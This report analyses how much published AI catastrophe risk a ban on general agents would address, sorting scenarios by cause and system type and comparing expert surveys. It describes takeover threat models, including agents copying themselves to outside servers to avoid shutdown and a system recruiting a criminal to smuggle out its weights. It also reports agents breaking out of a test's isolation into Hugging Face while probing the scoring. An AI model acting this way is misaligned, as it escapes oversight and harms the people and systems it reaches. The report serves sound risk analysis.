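# How much AI catastrophe risk a narrow-only rule would cover, judged from published estimates

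## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Surveys of AI researchers, panels of forecasters and individual authors have produced published estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, usually by some date this century. These estimates are judgements, because no AI catastrophe has happened yet from which to calculate a rate, and careful people's estimates differ widely. Much of the worry behind them concerns AI that can do most of what skilled people do and that acts without supervision. Some AI systems are much narrower. AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built, predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person but does nothing else, and the best chess programs are similarly specialised.

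This contrast has led some people to argue that developers should be free to make narrow systems as strong as they like but forbidden to make general ones. Here, a narrow-only regime means any rule of that sort, national or international.

If governments allowed only narrow AI, how much of the published risk would the rule address? Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent (the numbers here are invented). If she thinks eight of the ten points come from humans losing control of general systems, a rule that everyone obeyed could remove those eight. If she thinks eight come from terrorists using AI to design a pathogen, much of the risk might remain, because a narrow biology system could help them too. Her total is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to answer the question. Any answer is also an upper limit, because it assumes that everyone obeys the rule. Whether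 any government could enforce it is a separate question.

### Catastrophe, existential catastrophe and AI takeover

A catastrophe is an outcome above a stated threshold of harm, and each author chooses the threshold. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets it at widespread and significant harm, "such as several million fatalities", or severe disruption of the global order. Other authors use a fraction of the world's population. The choice affects both the total risk and the mix of causes, because a low threshold includes kinds of harm that a high one excludes. For example, an attack that kills three million people is a catastrophe by Chin's standard but would not count if the threshold were extinction.

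An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People could survive the second kind, for instance under a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. Chin treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones, so a person's probability of existential catastrophe should never exceed their probability of catastrophe over the same period.

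AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control of the world against human wishes. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) describe loss of control from power-seeking AI, in which systems resist oversight and work to extend their own autonomy. Takeover is close to the severe end of this category. They distinguish it from passive loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions, under pressure from competitors or out of trust in the machine, until nobody can follow the decisions well enough to intervene. This report does not count passive loss of control as takeover, because no system has acted against anyone.

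Takeover and existential catastrophe overlap but are not the same. An engineered plague could end humanity without any AI system being in control. AI systems could also, in principle, seize control and then treat people well. Anyone who reads a takeover estimate as an extinction estimate is assuming, often without noticing, that the two are equally likely.

### Four sources of risk

By 2019 most analysts divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the machine that misbehaved. Their counterexample was the European railways before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them,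 yet on one prominent but disputed reading of the war's origins, they helped cause it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added a structural perspective and a test for when it applies. If the danger would have stayed about the same even if one person had behaved better, the cause lies in the situation.

Their category of accidents covered any harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways. It included both a car that misreads the road and a highly competent system that pursues the wrong goal. Those two call for different rules, and newer schemes separate them. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) has four headings: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Chin distinguishes misalignment, where a system succeeds at something people did not want, from mistakes, where it fails at something they did want. The four sources used from here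 on follow DeepMind's headings, with "accident" in place of "mistakes".

- Misuse is harm that a person or group deliberately brings about with AI. A terrorist cell gets a model with expert knowledge of biology to help it make and release a pathogen.
- Misalignment is harm from a general agent that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. A company puts an agent in charge of its research, and the agent copies itself to outside servers so that no one can switch it off and interrupt the work.
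- Accident is harm from error or malfunction, with no hostile intent and no goal-seeking by the system. A self-driving car misjudges what is in front of it and crashes. For a catastrophe, a comparable failure would have to happen somewhere like a power grid.
- Structural risk is harm from the way AI changes incentives and power among people, firms and states, with no single culprit or fault. AI helps one nuclear power to track another's submarines, and the second, afraid of losing its ability to retaliate, strikes early in a crisis.

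The example for misalignment rests on an argument known as instrumental convergence. Whatever its goal, a sufficiently goal-directed agent will do better with more resources and without interference, so it has a reason to gather resources and resist interference. It is less clear how far experiments support this. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They warn that this label describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. They also note that the systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, so they are behind the current frontier. Laboratory work therefore cannot provide the missing number for misalignment, and the estimates have to come from people's judgement.

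Other schemes divide the risks differently, so a figure taken from one can easily mislead when used in another. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that governments support, has three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts loss of control under malfunctions, so a probability for "malfunctions" would mix misalignment with accident, which depend on general agents to very different degrees. Chin reviewed about a dozen overviews of this kind and found their categories "fairly subjective". Categories can also overlap, as the essay *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out for structural risk, so the hard cases need a sorting rule.

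### General agents and narrow systems

The most workable account of what makes an AI system general comes from the physicist Anthony Aguirre, whose *Keep the Future Human* (2025) breaks AGI down into three properties. Autonomy is independence of action. Generality is breadth of scope, including tasks the system wasn't trained for. Intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. A system can be strong in one property and weak in another. Aguirre rates self-driving cars as autonomous but narrow, and AlphaFold as highly intelligent but narrow. He rates GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, as general but weak in autonomy and short of expert level. In March 2025, he thought that only humans combined all three properties at a high level, and that the gravest dangers would come from AI that did so too. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign organisation, bases its proposed risk tiers on the same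 three properties.

A general agent is an AI system that acts on its own across most kinds of task at or above skilled human level. Aguirre sets a higher bar for "full" AGI, which has to match top experts on essentially every cognitive task. He calls anything beyond that superintelligence. A narrow system is an AI system for one domain. It may exceed humans there but cannot act across domains.

Many of today's most familiar AI products fit neither definition. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject and leaves it to a person to act on the answers is neither a narrow system nor an agent. Aguirre would keep many of these systems legal as "Tool AI", provided that humans stay in control. He concedes that it is hard to keep systems within this middle category, because a developer who pushes one of the three properties very far tends to raise the others. He writes that it may be difficult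 to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Developers already turn language models into agents by wrapping them in software that lets them use tools and work through a task step by step.

### What the proposals would forbid

The proposals closest to a narrow-only regime set different limits. Under Aguirre's hard cap on computation, no developer could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (a FLOP is one elementary arithmetic operation) or run one at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second until an international agreement lifted the limit. He set the training limit above what any developer had used by March 2025. The cap would apply whether or not a model can act.

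Aguirre would allow general agents below the cap, but their makers would need a national authority's approval before training and a safety case, meaning a documented argument that the risk is acceptably low, before release. They would also face strict liability, which makes them pay for harm even where nobody was negligent. Aguirre expects that most companies would then decline to build such systems until they could make them trustworthy. His proposal depends heavily on this forecast, because he admits that a cap is unlikely to stop a socially disruptive AGI "unless it is quite low". A fixed cap also weakens with time. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If large general models followed the same path, developers could match a capped model after three years with about a sixteenth of the computation.

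The campaign group ControlAI went further in 2024 with *A Narrow Path*. The first of the plan's three phases aims to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Developers could not build AI systems that improve other AI systems, can break out of their environment or operate without bounds, and they would have to keep general intelligence below the superhuman level. A system that only answers could break this last limit, which concerns how much a system can do across all tasks. In a later ControlAI brief, national regulators would apply their safety rules to models above certain compute thresholds and general-intelligence benchmarks, again without having to show that a model acts. Aguirre endorses *A Narrow Path* but thinks it would take more political will than his own plan.

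An open letter of October 2025 asks for a simpler rule, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until development can proceed safely and controllably and has strong public support, according to *Statement on Superintelligence*, a short entry about the letter in the You On AI Field Guide. General agents at roughly human level would stay legal. In the United States, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence much more broadly. Its main definition covers any system, autonomous or not, that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so.

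These differences affect how much risk a narrow-only rule would cover. A rule that bans only general agents would allow a chatbot that never acts by itself but can coach an amateur through producing a pathogen, so its misuse risk would remain. A rule like Sanders and Casar's would ban that chatbot once it matched human performance broadly enough, and so would cover more misuse than its advocates may have had in mind.

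A rule that starts only at superintelligence has the opposite effect, because it leaves human-level agents legal and they carry some misalignment risk. Aguirre thinks such agents might be manageable if development stopped there, but that competition and the systems' ability to improve themselves would keep it going. A reader who doubts that development would continue will see much less danger in the agents such a rule allows.

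Narrow systems could still be dangerous under any of the proposals. Aguirre, for example, would put an expert virology system in a stricter tier even if it were narrow and passive. From here on, the baseline is a rule that forbids general agents and permits everything else, including general systems that only answer questions. A proposal that also restricts those systems covers a larger share of the risk.

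Getting from the published estimates to that share takes six steps:

1. Sort the scenarios. Assign each route to catastrophe to one of the four sources, and note what type of AI system it needs.
2. Make the estimates comparable. Two figures belong side by side only if they share a threshold of harm and an end date, and if both or neither assume that advanced AI arrives.
3. Read off the shares, meaning how much of a total each source accounts for. Some surveys and authors give this directly, and elsewhere it takes inference.
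4. Judge dependence. For each source, ask how much of the risk would be gone in a world without general agents. For misalignment the definition settles this, and for the other three it is a matter of argument.
5. Calculate. Multiply each source's share by the part of it that depends on general agents, and add up the results.
6. Check the total against forecasts that come at the matter from another side, such as those that compare slow with fast AI progress.

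## Sorting scenarios by cause and by type of AI system

Most published schemes sort AI risks by cause. That is enough for many purposes, but judging a narrow-only regime also requires knowing the type of AI system involved. In a "misuse" scenario, someone who means harm could use a general agent, a chatbot or a program that only designs proteins, and the regime would take away only the general agent. An "accident" could likewise be a failure of a car's vision software or of an agent that runs a whole company.

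The four sources follow the headings of a Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which were designed for a different purpose. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) wanted to group harms that call for similar safeguards, so they separated them by features such as who, if anyone, has bad intent. They note that their areas apply to harms from AI in general, not just from AGI, and warn that the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive".

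To estimate what a ban on general agents would achieve, we need to record the type of system as well as the source of risk. Chin describes a precedent, a classification that sorted global catastrophic risks by the level of the AI (narrow, young or mature) and by whose agency was at work (human, machine, both, many agents or none). The grid here has the four sources as rows and three types of system as columns: general agents, general systems that only answer, and narrow systems.

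The table has no column for agents that handle many kinds of task below skilled human level. The baseline rule would leave these agents legal, so a scenario that needs nothing more capable shouldn't go under general agents. It belongs in an extra row for cases that don't fit.

### Rules for placing a scenario

Often only one of the four definitions fits a scenario, and the row is obvious. When more than one fits, the scenario goes in the row for the earliest cause without which the harm would not have happened. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They call this a combination of misuse and misalignment, which makes sense for people designing safeguards against both. This report counts it as misalignment, because the criminal joins in only after the system recruits him.

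The words "without which" are important because accidents nearly always have some pressure further back. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The pressure made their decision more likely, but the crash counts as an accident because other engineers could have left the braking on under the same pressure, and the car would have stopped. If every background pressure counted as the first cause, nearly all accidents in a competitive industry would be classed as structural risk.

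Each scenario goes in the column for the most general type of system it requires. If a narrow tool would be enough, it belongs in the column for narrow tools, even if a general agent could also do the job.

Some scenarios could involve more than one type of AI system, so their probability needs to be split between cells. Suppose a forecaster gives 2 per cent (an invented figure) to a pandemic that terrorists engineer with AI's help. She thinks half of such plots would need a chatbot's coaching and half would need only a design tool, so she should enter one percentage point in each cell. Entering two points in both would count the scenario twice, overstating misuse and shrinking the share of every other source.

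A final row should hold scenarios that the other definitions leave out. A narrow trading program that learned to make money by setting off market panics would be pursuing a goal nobody intended, so it wouldn't count as an accident, but it isn't a general agent, so it wouldn't count as misalignment either. Chin's list of catastrophic risks includes the carbon emissions of data centres, which have nothing to do with what the AI can do. Experts also tend to give some probability to scenarios outside the named categories. In a 2019 survey of researchers that Martin draws on in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, the median probability for "Other" scenarios was 20 per cent. Spreading that probability over the named rows would assume that the unknown risks resemble the known ones.

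The table shows where these rules put the main cases.

| Cause | General agent | General system that only answers | Narrow system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Coup carried out with obedient agents | Pandemic that amateurs could not cause without a chatbot's coaching | Pandemic that experts cause with a biological design tool |
| Misalignment | Takeover by agents with unintended goals | None, by definition | None, by definition |
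| Accident | Malfunction of an agent in charge of vital systems | Bad advice that officials follow in a crisis | Failure of the software that runs a power grid |
| Structural risk | War over the race to build general AI; most of gradual disempowerment | Part of a slow build-up of harms | War because AI can find hidden submarines; part of a slow build-up of harms |
| Unsorted | | | Narrow system that pursues an unintended goal |

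### Pandemics and coups

A pandemic engineered by terrorists counts as misuse whichever type of AI they use. In 2025, Chin identified two types that could help them. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could make existing methods easier to follow, and biological design tools, which are narrow, could help with the pathogen itself. Researchers disagreed about how much language models added to the risk. One study that Chin cites found no support in the literature for the claim that publicly available models significantly increase it, while another found that recent models could give motivated attackers significant guidance. Chin thought the danger was clearer when attackers combine both types of tool.

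The placement therefore depends on how much help the attackers need. Chin's historical parallel is the American anthrax attacks of 2001, which killed five people and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the perpetrator had highly sophisticated equipment and knew how to grow, dry and store the spores. AI could give someone like that only a better design, so the scenario goes in the narrow column. Amateurs might also need a chatbot to explain the design tool, which would put their plot in the middle column. It would go in the general-agent column only if they needed a system to do the work for them, such as ordering materials and directing laboratory staff. How often attackers would need that much help is disputed.

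Bales (2025) mentions in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that if AI spreads biological weapons to more states and groups, some could leak from laboratories or stores, as pathogens have leaked even from highly secure facilities. Although the leak would be an accident, the scenario stays under misuse because it depends on someone deliberately building a weapon.

The clearest case of misuse that needs general agents is a coup in which a president or company executive orders the agents to seize the state and they obey. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that AGI aligned with human goals still creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. So a laboratory that completely solved misalignment might increase the risk of this kind of misuse.

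The coup scenario is in the general column because a coup takes many cooperative people. In Chile in 1973, which Chin uses as a parallel for sudden loss of control, the armed forces overthrew Salvador Allende six months after his coalition had increased its share of the vote to 44 per cent. Plotters without an army would need a substitute for soldiers, police and administrators all at once, and only general agents could do so many jobs. Drones and surveillance software might be enough for a ruler who already had most of the army on his side. If that version seems likely, part of the scenario belongs in the narrow column.

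Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user's harmful instruction that goes against the developer's intent. If the head of the developing company orders a coup, their definition excludes it because the order doesn't go against that intent. The definition used here includes it because it doesn't depend on what the developer wanted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the concentration of power among systemic risks that accumulate, separately from misuse. That fits a slow drift of power towards a few firms better than a sudden seizure, so a broad scenario called "power concentration" needs to be split.

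### Failing infrastructure

Shah and colleagues illustrate a mistake with an AI agent that runs a power grid. The agent lacks the information that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes a power cut. They call the system an agent, but it needn't be a general one, because software that can do nothing else can balance a power grid by itself. The case therefore goes under accident in the narrow column, and a ban on general agents would not remove the danger.

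A general agent could malfunction too. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divide malfunctions into misalignment and "pure malfunctions". They think either could set off a loss of control once society has given AI systems enough access and authority. They expect that pure malfunctions might still occur now and then even if researchers solved the alignment problem. A ban on general agents would prevent accidents of this sort, so the whole accident row can't be labelled "narrow". Some accidents also belong in the middle column. In one of Martin's scenarios, companies rush unreliable systems into everyday use, and these cause errors in medicine, social work and diplomacy. For example, a diplomat in a crisis might trust a chatbot's mistaken reading of a rival's message.

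In another of Martin's scenarios, hackers backed by a rogue state release a computer virus against an enemy's financial services. The virus spreads through AI systems worldwide, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money and to essential services. The rule alone doesn't determine whether this is misuse or structural risk, because the answer depends on how fragile one thinks the network is. The collapse counts as misuse if it would not have happened without the hackers, but as structural risk if some bug or other attacker would soon have brought the network down anyway.

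The size of the accident entry also needs care. Bales observes that accidents happen without AI, so AI makes things worse only if it causes more harm than the systems it replaces. That could happen if AI makes more errors than people but is used because it costs less, or if it makes fewer errors but links so many systems together that a single failure spreads to all of them.

### War and slow decline

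Chin describes a war that grows out of a race between countries to develop AI, which makes relations so tense that almost any event could start the fighting. Nobody has to plan the war and no AI system has to fail, so it counts as structural risk. Choosing a column is harder, because the war could break out before anyone has built a general agent. It still belongs under general agents if the countries are racing for general AI, because a ban that everyone obeyed would remove the reason for that race. A race for better drones would go in the narrow column, and so would the crisis over nuclear submarines.

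Martin would put all these wars in a different row, because his "misuse" covers any catastrophe caused mainly by human decisions, including war, totalitarian rule and social decay as well as terrorism. He contrasts this with takeover by misaligned AI. A probability for misuse in his sense would be much larger than one in Shah and colleagues' sense, even if forecasters using the two definitions agreed about every scenario.

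Gradual disempowerment, an idea Kulveit and colleagues set out in 2025, involves no single disaster. Its cause is structural, since it takes the actions of many firms and governments, none of which intends the result. In Chin's version, people use capable AI ever more widely, it displaces them from the jobs they live on, and they eventually can't afford basic needs and lose their autonomy. Chin thinks it would be difficult to intervene at the start because people largely want the capabilities that begin the process. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study of loss of control because it is so uncertain.

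Most of the scenario seems to belong in the general-agent column. Replacing people across the economy takes systems that can do most jobs without supervision, which is close to the definition of a general agent. But thousands of narrow systems, each replacing one occupation, might together have the same effect, and chatbots might let one employee do the work of several. Anyone who takes these possibilities seriously has reason to divide the scenario between the columns.

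Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. In the paper's illustration of accumulative risk, set in 2040, fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Blackouts then bring down already unstable financial markets, riots follow, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

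Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. This makes a worldwide collapse more believable, but it is weaker evidence that the collapse would be permanent, which an existential catastrophe requires. The scenario therefore fits more easily into estimates with a lower threshold of harm.

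This scenario is structural because it doesn't depend on any single disruption. It belongs under several types of AI system, since surveillance and fabricated media don't need general agents, while the loss of so many jobs might. Kasirzadeh notes that the core argument holds for both general AI and narrower systems with extreme capabilities in particular domains.

Bales's polycrisis model is similar. It claims that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these will interact to do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and that the total will amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales assumes that power stays spread among many human institutions, that change remains slow enough for people to follow, and that no "unbounded and insatiable" agents appear. The last assumption rules out only agents that would conquer the world to make paperclips. He still expects agents to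 multiply, and one of his examples is an AI chief executive, so the whole model doesn't belong in the narrow column.

Interactions between harms are awkward to count, as Bales notes when he warns about double counting. Suppose that mass unemployment due to general agents would by itself bring a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, that cyberattacks with narrow tools would also bring 1 per cent, and that the two together would bring 5 per cent (the numbers are invented). A forecaster who enters five points under each harm counts the same catastrophe twice. If she enters one under each, she leaves out three points. Splitting those three points evenly would give each harm 2.5, but a ban on general agents would remove four points, because only the 1 per cent from cyberattacks would remain. The three extra points can't arise without general agents, and the column rule counts them under general agents.

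### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in was far from a catastrophe, but people could reasonably disagree about which row it belongs in.

The incident could count as misalignment because OpenAI did not intend the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. It could also count as an accident, because the agents were supposed to be isolated and the isolation failed. Investigators of a leak from a biological laboratory would likewise look first at the containment. Misuse is the weakest of the three classifications because nobody meant to harm Hugging Face, though people had deliberately set the agents to practise hacking and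 the attack was real.

Under the first-cause rule, the case is an accident if the barrier was already faulty when the test began, because the fault came first. It is misalignment if the barrier would have held against anything except agents looking for a way round it.

The harm needed agents in either case, because a system that only answers can't break into anything by itself. Whether these agents were good enough at enough kinds of task to count as general is debatable. If they were, a forecaster who files the case under accident and later assumes that most accidents come from narrow software would wrongly conclude that a narrow-only rule couldn't have prevented the break-in. It's safer to record the type of system for each scenario than to infer it later from the cause.

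### Where careful sorters still differ

There is a lot of disagreement about how to classify negligence. For example, a company under pressure from its competitors might release an agent it has barely tested, and the agent might seize power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) divides the causes into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs, and this scenario involves elements of the last three. Under the four sources used here, it counts as misalignment if one company's caution would have prevented the harm. If a rival would have released a similar agent a month later, the case for calling it structural is stronger. People who agree on every fact about the company may therefore classify the scenario differently because they disagree about what the rival would have done.

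Sorting is also harder because people interpret the category names differently. In an online discussion headed *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant interpreted the post to mean that negligence falls between accident and misuse and might account for most of the probability of existential catastrophe. Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's lead author, replied that when a company deploys a product, "accident" suggests blame to him, as with Boeing's 737 MAX, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Someone who thinks "accident" excuses the company will put fewer cases in that category than Shah would.

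Many of these disputes about cause matter little if the sorter also records which type of AI system each scenario needs. Martin would classify the war over general AI as misuse and Chin's description makes it structural, but a ban on general agents would prevent it either way. Gradual disempowerment is a harder case. Two forecasters might both give it three points out of a total of ten and file it under structural risk, while one thinks it needs general agents and the other thinks narrow systems would be enough. They would agree on the risk from every cause but differ by three points on how much risk the ban could remove.

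## Choosing estimates and making them comparable

Most published estimates are bare totals: one probability of catastrophe, with no indication of where the risk comes from. Two totals can differ, or agree by accident, because the people behind them answered different questions. Anyone comparing them should write down six things beside each figure:

- Outcome: how bad the event has to be.
- Horizon: the date by which it has to happen, if there is one.
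- Condition: whether the forecaster had to assume that advanced AI arrives.
- Respondents: who answered, and how the organisers found them.
- Average: whether the figure is a mean or a median.
- Regulation: whether the forecaster has already allowed for rules that governments may adopt.

### How wording moves the total

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading venues. Respondents were randomly assigned one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In a separate question, respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100 per cent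 probability among long-run outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad.

| Question in the 2023 survey | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment, no end date | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it, no end date | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming machines that outdo people at every task | 2,704 | 9.0% | 5% |

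The third row should be no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Yet its mean is 3.2 points higher and its median is double. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves, but the gap is larger than chance differences between the groups would usually produce, and the same thing happened in 2022 (20.5 per cent against 15.7). A likely explanation is that a named route to disaster is easier to imagine than an unnamed one.

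The end date made surprisingly little difference. The mean estimate from respondents given a 100-year limit was 1.8 points below the mean from those given no limit, a gap that could be due to chance. Respondents may think nearly all the risk falls in the next century, or they may have paid little attention to the date, in which case their answers are not precise estimates of the risk by 2123.

The order is also odd for the last row, which is conditional on the arrival of machines that outdo people at everything. If such machines are the main danger, this condition should raise the probability of disaster, but the question produced the lowest mean. The format probably matters more than the condition, because respondents had to divide 100 per cent among good, middling and bad outcomes.

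To make a conditional estimate unconditional, we multiply it by the chance that its condition comes true. If someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent assuming advanced AI arrives by 2050, and the chance of its arriving by then at 50 per cent, her unconditional estimate is 5 per cent, plus whatever risk she sees from weaker systems. The chance of arrival is hard to estimate. In 2023, researchers' combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. The two definitions sound nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues couldn't explain the gap.

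The outcome is also loosely defined. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on their methods that she doesn't know how much of the probability respondents gave was for literal extinction. Some mentioned other disasters in their written comments. She adds that "extinction" may make people think of different causes than "permanent and severe human disempowerment" does. This matters for a narrow-only rule because "extinction" more readily brings to mind an engineered plague, while "disempowerment" more readily brings to mind rule by machines.

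### Means, medians and the December 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, the organisers wrote to 19,874 researchers who had published in the same six venues. They received 2,052 responses, a response rate of about 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. On the general question, the mean answer was 18.3 per cent and the median was 10 per cent. Across all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the 1,489 answers were at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent were at least 25 per cent.

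The mean exceeds the median because a minority gave very high estimates. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1, 10 and 25 per cent, so a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1 per cent or less and another quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. Neither average describes a view that most researchers share.

The median on the general question doubled from 5 to 10 per cent between 2023 and 2024, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People favour round numbers, so a median tends to jump from one popular answer to the next. Only 51 per cent of the 2024 answers were at or above 10, so the median would have been lower if two in every hundred respondents had answered below 10 instead. The doubling is therefore a poor summary of how researchers' views changed.

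Whichever average is more accurate, means have an advantage for working out source shares, because the means of the parts add up to the mean total. Median parts generally don't add up to the median total. Suppose three forecasters split their totals between misuse and misalignment (the numbers are invented). The first gives 10 points to misuse and none to misalignment, the second does the reverse, and the third gives one point to each. Their totals are 10, 10 and 2, so the median total is 10, but the medians for misuse and misalignment are 1 each, which add up to only 2. The means are about 3.7 each, and before rounding they add up exactly to the mean total of about 7.3.

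### Who answers, and how the question leads them

The 2023 results drew criticism. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said that many questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that he declined to take part after reading them. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, regretted taking part because the extinction questions didn't specify a mechanism. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objected that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations in the effective altruism movement, which has long campaigned on AI's existential risks.

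People who fear AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. AI Impacts replies that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that about 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit because of the later questions. Its best evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5 per cent, as everyone else. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and tended to give higher risk figures, so their underrepresentation lowered the overall estimate.

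Dietterich's refusal shows that some sceptics decline to take part. An informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that perhaps 10 per cent of non-respondents had reasons of this kind, although only 12 people replied to it. With a response rate of 15 per cent, such sceptics would make up about 8.5 per cent of everyone invited. If all of them would have answered zero and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the true median is at about the 45th percentile of the answers given. AI Impacts says the figure there was still 5 per cent, so the 2023 median would not change. The 2024 median would fall below 10 per cent, because under the same assumptions only about 46 per cent of those invited would give 10 per cent or more.

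Framing effects are harder to rule out. A team led by the economist Ezra Karger asked college graduates about AI extinction risk in two ways. One group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the other group's. AI Impacts responds that someone who really means 0.0001 per cent would naturally enter 0 or 1, and that it's hard to see why they would enter 5. It also points out that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. Both replies are reasonable, but they don't show which format gives more accurate estimates.

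The two defences are also in some tension. To show that enthusiasts aren't driving the result, AI Impacts relies on people who have barely considered the question, whose numbers deserve the least weight as forecasts. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. Grace largely accepts this. She calls the figures rough estimates and thinks their main value is in disproving the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. The survey supports that conclusion well, but it is much weaker evidence for choosing between 5 and 10 per cent.

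*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) objects more broadly that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. This is true of every estimate used here, and it is a good reason to carry a range through the calculation. It is a weaker reason to ignore the estimates, since a government that decides against a rule is also relying on a guess about the risk.

Other groups give different totals. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety gave a median of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with current and former staff of the leading laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put extinction at about one in two, and Neel Nanda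 of Google DeepMind put it at no less than 10 per cent. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety teams are over-represented, so an average of their answers would mostly reflect who Palisade knows. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Kauk thinks the models probably echo published polls, so their 10 per cent shouldn't count as an independent estimate.

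### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most careful comparison of different kinds of forecaster is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Karger and colleagues published the journal version in 2025 as *Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Existential Risk*. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters (generalists with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and existential risk. They first forecast alone, then worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and could revise their numbers. The tournament offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning.

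Unlike AI Impacts, the organisers defined the outcomes precisely. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 was 12 per cent among AI experts and 2.1 per cent among superforecasters. For AI-caused extinction, the medians were 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent.

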